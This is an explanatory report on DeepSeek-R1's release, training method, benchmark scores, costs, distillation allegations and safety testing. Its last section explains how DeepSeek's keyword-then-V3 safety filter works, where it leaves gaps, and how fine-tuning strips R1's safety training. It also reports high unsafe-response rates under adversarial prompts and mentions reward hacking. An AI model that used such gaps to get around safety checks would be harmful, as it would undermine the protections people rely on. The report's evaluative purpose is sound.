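# The January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 and what it shows about gradual and sudden exposure to AI capabilities

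## What DeepSeek released, and in what order

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working at length before it answers, and DeepSeek said it performed on par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. Anyone could download R1 or use it for free in DeepSeek's phone app, where they could also read its working. A week later, the app ranked first among free apps in Apple's US store and technology shares were falling (Bloomberg, *China's DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff*, 2025).

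Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier, which owned and financed it. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before R1, and even on the day its app reached first place, Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) contained little about the firm itself. R1 is now an old model, as DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash that September. The episode is still of interest because of the channels through which a new ability reached people and how much warning they had.

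### The terms

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. A base model is one trained only to predict text, with no further training in conversation or reasoning.

Most people use these models through a hosted service. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and gives customers access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send questions and receive answers. The developer can change the model, limit it or switch it off. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the model has open weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer may still keep other parts private. DeepSeek described R1 as fully open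 source, but did not release the training data.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words, with false starts and second checks, while the answer takes a line. A hosted service can display the trace or hide it. People who have the trace can learn from it, and so can other models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Usually a small model learns from a large one's outputs and picks up part of its skill at much lower cost.

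Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successively stronger models early, so that developers and society can learn and adapt at each step. The argument for it is that people cope better with several small surprises than with one big one. Capability exposure is the point at which people outside the developer can use, study or react to what a model can do. Exposure can come well after the capability itself, since a laboratory may keep a model private for months. It can also come at different times for different people. A subscriber to a chat service may have used a capability for half a year before a researcher who needs the weights can examine it.

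### From o1-preview to the app

OpenAI's o1 is the natural comparison because DeepSeek measured R1 against it. The database behind Epoch AI's *o1-preview* lists that early version of the model as released on 12 September 2024 with closed weights. The full o1 followed on 5 December, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it on a livestream. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024) reports that OpenAI offered it first to paying ChatGPT subscribers, alongside a new $200-a-month tier with unlimited use.

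DeepSeek first responded between those two dates, on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website, reported scores at the level of o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised that open models and an API were "coming soon". Users turned the preview on with a switch labelled "Deep Think" and could send it 50 messages a day, according to TestingCatalog's *r1-lite-preview from DeepSeek AI surpasses o1-preview in reasoning*. They could also watch the reasoning trace appear in real time, whereas OpenAI showed its users only a summary. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* immediately pointed out this difference and noted that DeepSeek had set no date for the open release.

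Two months before R1, a free preview of a reasoning model with a visible trace was on the web under a name that began with "R1". It was a different, smaller model. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, put the preview's base model at fewer than the 236 billion parameters of DeepSeek's previous generation. In January, the same company's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* confirmed that R1 had more parameters and a different base. DeepSeek never published the preview's weights, so people who tried it in November could see roughly what was coming but could not examine the model itself.

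On 26 December, DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 was built, and released its weights and a paper. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any given piece of text. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded that the weights had gone up a day earlier without documentation, and called that first appearance "mysterious". He also quoted the V3 paper's statement that, in the last stage of V3's training, DeepSeek had distilled reasoning ability into it from the "DeepSeek-R1 series of models". DeepSeek therefore had working R1-type models in house before the end of December, and some of their abilities reached the public through V3 almost a month before anyone could download R1.

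DeepSeek next announced its app, on 15 January, as a free assistant running on V3 with web search and a Deep-Think mode (DeepSeek, 2025). It did not name the model behind that mode. The Deep-Think switch on its website had run R1-Lite-Preview since November, so that model is the most likely candidate for the app's first days too.

Published accounts give at least five different dates for the app's launch. Reuters, relying on the app-data firm Sensor Tower, gave 10 January. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch* gave 11 January, citing QuestMobile, a Chinese data company. TestingCatalog's *DeepSeek launches iOS and Android apps, challenging ChatGPT with free AI tools* gave 12 January, and Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* (2025) gave 13 January. DeepSeek's own notice is dated 15 January.

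Most of the disagreement probably comes from people dating different events. Sensor Tower tracks the app stores, so the 10th should be the day the app first appeared in Apple's. The 11th may only reflect the time difference, since an evening in California is already the next day in China. The 12th and 13th look like the days technology sites noticed the app. Pandaily reported then that only an iPhone version existed, and TestingCatalog, despite its headline, described an iPhone app whose users were asking for an Android one. DeepSeek's notice of the 15th lists Google Play and the main Android stores alongside Apple's, so the company seems to have waited to announce the app until both versions were ready. QuestMobile's account fits this explanation least well, because it dates the Android version to the 11th too. 10 January is the best answer for when Americans with iPhones could first install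 the app.

### What arrived on 20 January

Five days after announcing the app, DeepSeek (2025) announced R1. The release had these parts:

- The weights of R1 and of R1-Zero, both built on V3's base model and both of the same size as V3. R1-Zero is an experimental sibling that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers without first showing it worked examples. It makes a poor product, because its traces are hard to read and sometimes mix English and Chinese. Its value is to researchers.
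- The weights of six smaller models, which DeepSeek made by distillation. It took existing open models, four from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba and two from the Llama family of the American company Meta, and trained them on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. DeepSeek's model card, the descriptive page that accompanies the weights, gives their sizes as 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters for Qwen and 8 and 70 billion for Llama.
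- A paper on the training method, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).
- Access through the API, under the model name "deepseek-reasoner". DeepSeek (2025) charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word) and $0.55 per million tokens of input, or $0.14 where its servers had recently processed the same input.
- R1 itself in the existing website and app, behind the DeepThink switch.

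DeepSeek changed its legal terms on the same day. It had published earlier models under its own licence and now switched to the MIT License, a short, standard licence that allows commercial use and modification. It also changed the user agreement of its hosted service to let customers train other models on R1's outputs. In the press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the company said it changed the licence because non-standard licences cause trouble for developers, and the user agreement because it wanted to promote sharing.

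The parts of the release suited different users. Running the full R1 takes a data-centre server, and DeepSeek warned on the model card that Transformers, the library most developers use to load such models, did not yet support it directly. The distilled models needed no special setup, and the smallest fits on a laptop. Someone with only a phone could use just the app. Jiang reported in *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store* that DeepSeek offered R1 there free and without limits, while OpenAI charged at least $20 a month for limited access to o1.

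The table sets out what outsiders could get from each model in the sequence.

| Date | Model | Weights | Reasoning trace | Price to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | Summary only | Paid ChatGPT plans |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | Not published | Shown in full | Free, 50 messages a day |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Closed | Summary only | From $20 a month; unlimited for $200 |
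| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | Published | None (not a reasoning model) | Free in the app from January; API by volume |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Published | Shown in full | Free in the app; API by volume |

R1 is the only reasoning model in the table with published weights, a visible trace and no charge. Each of those features had already appeared elsewhere in the table. Alibaba's Qwen team had already released a reasoning model with open weights, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024. It performed well below R1 in DeepSeek's comparisons.

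On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights and updated its website and app to offer the model, so people with their own servers and people with only a phone got access on the same day. The record of changes in DeepSeek's repository on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has an entry from that date reading "Release DeepSeek-R1". People often describe the January release as simultaneous, which is accurate for 20 January. DeepSeek's press release likewise said the company was releasing R1 and "simultaneously open-sourcing the model weights".

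Much of what DeepSeek released was already public when R1 came out on 20 January. The app was ten days old, R1's base model had been public for almost four weeks, and DeepSeek's website had been showing reasoning traces to any visitor for two months. R1's arrival was easy to miss even inside the app, because users got V3 unless they turned on DeepThink. Some of the people who made the app famous may therefore never have used R1. When Reuters reported a week later that the app had overtaken ChatGPT, it still named V3 as the model that powered the app.

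Whether this exposure was gradual or sudden depends on who was exposed. It was gradual for people who followed the field and paid for ChatGPT, who had 130 days between o1-preview and R1 and could try several models in between. Researchers who wanted the weights of a model at o1's level had none until 20 January, when they got everything DeepSeek was going to publish. Most of the public, and apparently many investors, first took notice in the following week, so their exposure was closer to sudden.

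Supporters of iterative deployment could argue that the steps in the long run-up were visible to anyone who looked. A critic could reply that the events of 27 January show those steps plainly did not prepare people. Both would be relying on a single case, in which a new model, free access, a visible trace and published weights all reached the public within days of each other. Nobody can rerun the month with one of them left out, so it is unclear whether the episode tells us anything about gradual versus sudden exposure to AI capabilities.

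## How R1 was trained, what it scored and what it cost

The paper DeepSeek released with R1's weights in January 2025 described the training method and the scores. People reacting to R1 that month could read how it was trained, but DeepSeek had published a training cost only for V3, the model R1 was built on. In September, the journal *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* with more on the training data, the safety tests and the cost. R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

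### Group Relative Policy Optimization

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. DeepSeek used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had published it in 2024, so the algorithm was already public when R1 came out. One round goes like this:

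1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A fixed rule gives each answer a reward. A mathematics answer gets 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. For a programming problem, the software runs the model's code against test cases.
3. The training software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that answer did than the rest of its group.
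4. The software changes the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, within limits on how far it can push.

The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If only the first of four answers in a group is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. Correct answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so a single correct answer in a group of 16 gets about +3.87.

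The limits in step 4 depend on a ratio, ρ, which is the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each answer, GRPO tries to maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common choice. Once the correct answer in the example is 1.2 times as likely as before, its term stops growing at 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08, and the update gains nothing by pushing further. DeepSeek set ε to 10, which is very loose. An answer can become 11 times as likely before the cap applies, and the lower limit of −9 never applies, because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

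The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight, β, of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Both choices let the model change a lot over a long training run.

The standard alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one of its settings at the usual value, but came close once DeepSeek tuned that setting. On this evidence GRPO is easier to run and takes less computing power, but it's less clear that it produces a better model.

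If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, GRPO teaches the model nothing, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all*, and concluded that DeepSeek had to start from a model that was already a decent guesser. The arithmetic supports his conclusion. A group of 16 answers has only about a 15% chance of including a correct one if the model gets the question right once in 100 attempts, but about a 93% chance if it gets the question right 15% of the time.

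DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on competition mathematics. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. The method began to work on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, which made it the purest test of the method. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the markers.

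DeepSeek did not use the usual neural network to score answers, because over a long run a model can find poor answers that such a network rates highly, a failure known as reward hacking. A rule that compares a number with the known answer is much harder to fool, but it restricts training to questions with checkable answers, so DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs. Its reinforcement learning used fewer than 100,000 reasoning questions: about 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

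DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, by averaging its accuracy over many sampled answers to each problem. Accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. The January version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0%, and the higher figure in the revised version probably reflects a later point in the run. V3, which DeepSeek had built from the same base with conventional training, scored 39.2%.

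The gains came mostly on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek described one passage of the model's working as an "aha moment", an interpretation that other researchers dispute.

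R1-Zero was much less impressive outside problems with checkable answers. It scored 46.6% on a test of following formatting instructions, against 86.1% for V3.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek wanted R1 to have R1-Zero's reasoning ability and produce output that people could read and use. DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and trained it in four stages.

In the first stage, the cold start, DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand worked examples. Most came from correct R1-Zero answers that people and V3 had rewritten to be readable. The second stage was reinforcement learning like that used for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.

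In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate training data. The model answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct, legible answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. Simple rules could not mark some of the answers, so DeepSeek used V3 to check those against reference answers. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, partly reused from V3's training data. The full set had 804,745 samples, roughly half of them mathematics and a quarter code. DeepSeek then went back to V3's base model and trained it on the whole set.

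The fourth stage was a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept the fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic, and added neural networks to score helpfulness and harmlessness, because fixed rules can't grade open-ended writing such as a poem. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming-contest problems, a kind of failure DeepSeek had avoided with R1-Zero.

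DeepSeek tested the model after each stage on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems sorted by difficulty. The table shows the percentage solved, with R1-Zero for comparison.

| Model | Medium problems | Hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| After the cold start | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| After training on the 804,745 samples | 81.4 | 33.2 |
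| R1 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

Most of the improvement in programming came by the end of the second stage. The difference between R1-Zero and the finished R1 is far larger in everyday use. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares answers to general requests, R1-Zero won 24.7% of its comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. R1-Zero still scored higher on a few tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against R1's 71.5%), and a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). Making the model pleasant to use may have weakened its reasoning somewhat.

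### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. Newer models have long since passed these January 2025 scores.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
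| Codeforces | Programming contests, rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests, % solved | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software, % fixed | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages, % correct | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 score about the same on mathematics and programming contests. The 0.6-point gap on AIME is about a fifth of one problem, since the 2024 exam had 30 problems across two papers. o1 is clearly ahead on factual questions and code editing, and somewhat ahead on science. DeepSeek's statement that R1 performed on par with o1 is true of the kinds of problem it trained R1 on with reinforcement learning, but too generous to R1 overall.

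DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports rather than testing the model itself, explaining that o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China. The two columns may therefore reflect somewhat different test conditions.

A model can also score well because it saw the questions in training. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but conceded that this does not catch paraphrases. The AIME of February 2025 is a better check because it was held after R1's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for V3. R1's score fell only from about 80% to 75%, so memorised questions can't explain much of it.

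Early evidence also came from outside DeepSeek. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January, four days after its release. This ranking adjusted for the style of the answers.

R1 reached these scores by writing out long reasoning. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Whoever runs R1 therefore pays some of its cost each time someone asks a question.

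### What the training cost

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 itself in the *Nature* version. Training took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating training samples took 5,000.

The R1-Zero run used 512 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek wrote the number of chips as "64*8", and some reports dropped the asterisk and printed 648. The correct number is 512, because 512 chips running for 198 hours comes to about 101,000 chip-hours, which matches the total DeepSeek reported, while 648 chips would come to about 128,000.

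The $294,000 does not include the cost of training the base model, V3. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* cites DeepSeek's technical report for that figure, which is $5.576 million for 2.788 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, at the same $2 an hour. Together the two come to about $5.87 million, of which R1 accounts for 5%.

That total covers the computing for the final training runs and leaves out much of what DeepSeek spent. DeepSeek acknowledged in the V3 report that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", as quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. (An ablation experiment removes one part of a system to see how much it contributed.) Capacity Media's *Behind the DeepSeek hype* adds data collection, salaries, hardware purchases, failed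 versions of the model, cooling and maintenance to the excluded costs. It also quotes Martin Vechev, a professor at ETH Zürich, who called the roughly $6 million figure "somewhat misleading".

The R1 paper describes several pieces of work that DeepSeek left out of the $294,000. DeepSeek ran preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using a different type of chip, and tried reinforcement learning on small models without success. It also tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning separately and using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that explores many possible continuations, but dropped both.

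Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are much higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating costs, with more than $500 million going on GPUs, the chips used for training. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports these figures. They include chips that DeepSeek can use for many models and for serving customers, so neither they nor the $294,000 figure shows what R1 cost in total.

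The fairest comparison is with the training cost of another model. In *deepseek debates*, SemiAnalysis put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. It stressed that Anthropic needed far more than this to operate, for the same reasons as DeepSeek. On that basis, V3 and R1 together were several times cheaper to train than a leading American model. That is impressive, but it does not mean that DeepSeek had built a frontier laboratory for $6 million.

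The $294,000 is more useful as an estimate of the cost of adding reasoning to a strong base model once the method is known. From 20 January, anyone with V3's base model, DeepSeek's paper, suitable training questions and a few hundred thousand dollars for computing could realistically attempt the same thing.

### Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's outputs?

Soon after the release, OpenAI and its backer Microsoft accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. If they were right, some of R1's ability came from OpenAI's work, and the low cost would be misleading in another way. OpenAI made its fullest accusation to a US House committee. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in April that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek had "circumvented" OpenAI's safeguards to extract reasoning from its models and speed up R1's development. OpenAI also said DeepSeek had used OpenAI models to grade R1's answers and to filter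 and transform training data.

In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" when R1 came out. None of them published the records that would let an outsider check these claims.

The charge is plausible on technical grounds, because distillation works well. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another, trained on samples prepared with R1, scored 72.6%. A company that wanted a reasoning model quickly would have had good reason to copy from a stronger one.

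During peer review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages it had collected to train V3's base model included answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not included them deliberately. Their presence matters because GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train R1, strengthens answers that the base model can already sometimes produce, and the OpenAI text may have helped the base model produce them.

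DeepSeek tested whether the method depends on such text by repeating the R1-Zero procedure on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before the release of o1-preview, so its training data could not have included anything o1 wrote after that release. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without examples from o1, but weaker evidence about R1, which scored more than three times as high and started from a much larger base model with different training data.

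The experts Scientific American interviewed mostly accepted DeepSeek's account. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's method was good enough without them.

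Tunstall's argument shows that DeepSeek could have made R1 without copying, but not that it did. DeepSeek's denial, at least as Scientific American reported it, is also narrower than the charge, because it covers reasoning examples but not whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade answers or clean data. The unpublished training data might settle some of this. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, an AI-governance researcher complained that even the R1 paper's 83 pages of supplementary material do not explain where the data came from or how DeepSeek collected it.

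The US government took up the accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies described a DeepSeek campaign running since late 2024, which they said had supplied training data for both V3 and R1. They also called the $5.6 million figure for V3 "misleading" because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, but they gave no estimate themselves. China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026).

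The agencies' case is hard to apply to the R1 of January 2025. SecureWorld lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted: Claude 3.7 and several later Claude models, previews of Gemini 2.5, several GPT-4 variants, GPT-5 and Grok 4. All of these except some of the GPT-4 variants came out after R1, the earliest in February 2025. DeepSeek could not have used the newer models for the R1 it released on 20 January, but it could have used them for later versions, since it updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May under the same names. The list also omits o1, whose reasoning DeepSeek would have had the strongest motive to copy in late 2024.

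The agencies may have unreleased evidence about that earlier period. Based on the public evidence, text written by OpenAI's models almost certainly reached R1 through its base model, and DeepSeek may well have taken more through OpenAI's API. Nobody has shown publicly that R1's reasoning came from that text, and the experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that R1 could have learned to reason without it.

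## What the open weights gave away that the hosted service kept

People who downloaded R1 in January 2025 got the trained model and permission to do almost anything with it, but not the filter that DeepSeek uses with the model in its hosted service. DeepSeek's later tests suggest that this filter accounts for much of the service's safety.

### What the licence allows

R1's MIT License lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the licensed material, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. A company could build R1 into a paid product, retrain it on its own data, or sell access to it in competition with DeepSeek. It did not have to pay DeepSeek or, according to the press release translated by Geopolitechs, apply for permission.

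DeepSeek had released the weights of earlier models on stricter terms. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that DeepSeek had put the code for V2 and V3 under the MIT License but the weights under its own agreement. That agreement prohibited some uses, including military ones, which the MIT License does not. The contributor also warned that the MIT License alone does not make R1 open source by the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The definition also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data, and the January release included no training code and little about the data.

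People who run R1 on their own hardware can train other models on its outputs under the same licence. The licence does not cover customers of DeepSeek's API, so DeepSeek had to change its user agreement as well. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it kept the same name in the API, so customers moved to the new version automatically and lost access to the old one. DeepSeek can also block an abusive customer. It can't replace a downloaded copy or stop someone from using it. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in the January weights, DeepSeek could repair its own service quickly, but could only ask people running downloaded copies to switch.

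Deleting the files from Hugging Face would not help much either, since the licence lets anyone who has a copy pass it on. Scientific American reported that R1 had been downloaded from the site 10.9 million times by September 2025. That figure includes repeated and automated downloads, so the number of people and organisations with a working copy is much smaller, but a few hundred copies would be enough to make R1 impossible to recall.

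Iterative deployment relies on learning from each release. A developer can use what it learns to correct a model it hosts, but if it has published the weights, it can only apply the lesson to its next model.

### The filter that stayed behind

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. As the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains, it works in three steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's query with a list of keywords that often come up in unsafe conversations. If nothing matches, the conversation continues.
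2. If there is a match, the software sends the query and R1's response to DeepSeek-V3, together with a list of 11 safety standards. V3 assesses whether the response breaks any of them.
3. The system uses that assessment to decide whether to retract the conversation.

The keyword list avoids the expense of having a second large model review every conversation. As a result, though, the second model may never review an unsafe answer to an innocuous-looking question.

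The 11 standards cover dangers such as violence, self-harm and advice on crime. They also cover responses that would only embarrass a company, such as stock tips and promises of refunds or upgrades that a chatbot cannot deliver. One standard requires responses to follow local laws and policies, which in China include political censorship.

None of this comes with the weights. They do include the safety training from the last stage of R1's development, when DeepSeek rewarded the model for harmless responses. But anyone with the weights can remove that protection by training the model further, as DeepSeek acknowledged.

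Developers can rebuild most of the filter because V3's weights are public and DeepSeek has published the instructions it gives V3, though not the keyword list. Those instructions appeared only in the later version of the paper. DeepSeek recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service add a similar filter, but the licence does not require it.

### How much difference the filter makes

DeepSeek measured the difference with its own set of questions. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The subjects were grouped under discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the responses into three categories. A safe response engages with the question and points out the risks, an unsafe one breaks ethical or safety standards, and a rejection is a refusal by either the model or the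 filter.

DeepSeek then repeated the test with adversarial prompts, which combine the same questions with wording meant to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the percentage of responses in each category, and the rest were safe.

| System | Unsafe, ordinary questions | Rejected, ordinary questions | Unsafe, adversarial prompts | Rejected, adversarial prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
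| R1 without the filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (72B) | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

The filter removes about two-thirds of R1's unsafe responses to ordinary questions and 95% of its unsafe responses to adversarial prompts. Without the filter, R1 responds unsafely to about six in seven adversarial prompts.

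The filter works almost entirely by refusing to answer. Under adversarial prompts, R1 gave safe answers 12.2% of the time without the filter and 8.4% with it, while rejections rose from 1.9% to 87.3%. That is reasonable for a company protecting a public service, but the filter doesn't make the model itself any better at handling difficult questions.

DeepSeek tested the American models with whatever filters their developers use, so it is fair to compare them with R1 with its filter. A downloaded copy of R1 is better compared with V3 without the filter. Without filters, R1 responded unsafely more than twice as often as V3 under adversarial prompts. DeepSeek attributes the vulnerability of open models to the lack of a filter in local copies, but that can't explain this gap, since neither model had one. The two share a base model, so something in R1's later training probably made it easier to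 manipulate, and the reasoning training is an obvious candidate.

DeepSeek's summary of the results also makes the weights sound safer than they are. It says that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. The results with the filter support that claim, since 6.6% of responses on the subject were unsafe, but without the filter 28.9% were.

R1 looks better on public safety tests. On five of the six tests DeepSeek reported, it scored between 94.8% and 97.5%, close to its rivals. The exception was HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributed the poor result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a well-known song. R1 should arguably refuse such requests, but they are much less worrying than requests for help with violence.

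DeepSeek also tested R1 on 9,330 questions in 50 languages. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it. The test gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer, so a service that refused every question would score 80%, more than R1 without the filter. Part of the filter's advantage therefore comes from how the test was scored.

### How far to trust the figures

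Using a model as the judge makes it practical to grade thousands of responses, but the judge makes mistakes. DeepSeek compared a sample of GPT-4o's labels with human labels and found they agreed more than 95% of the time. It did not give the sample size. It rewrote the judge's instructions for the adversarial test but did not report a new agreement rate.

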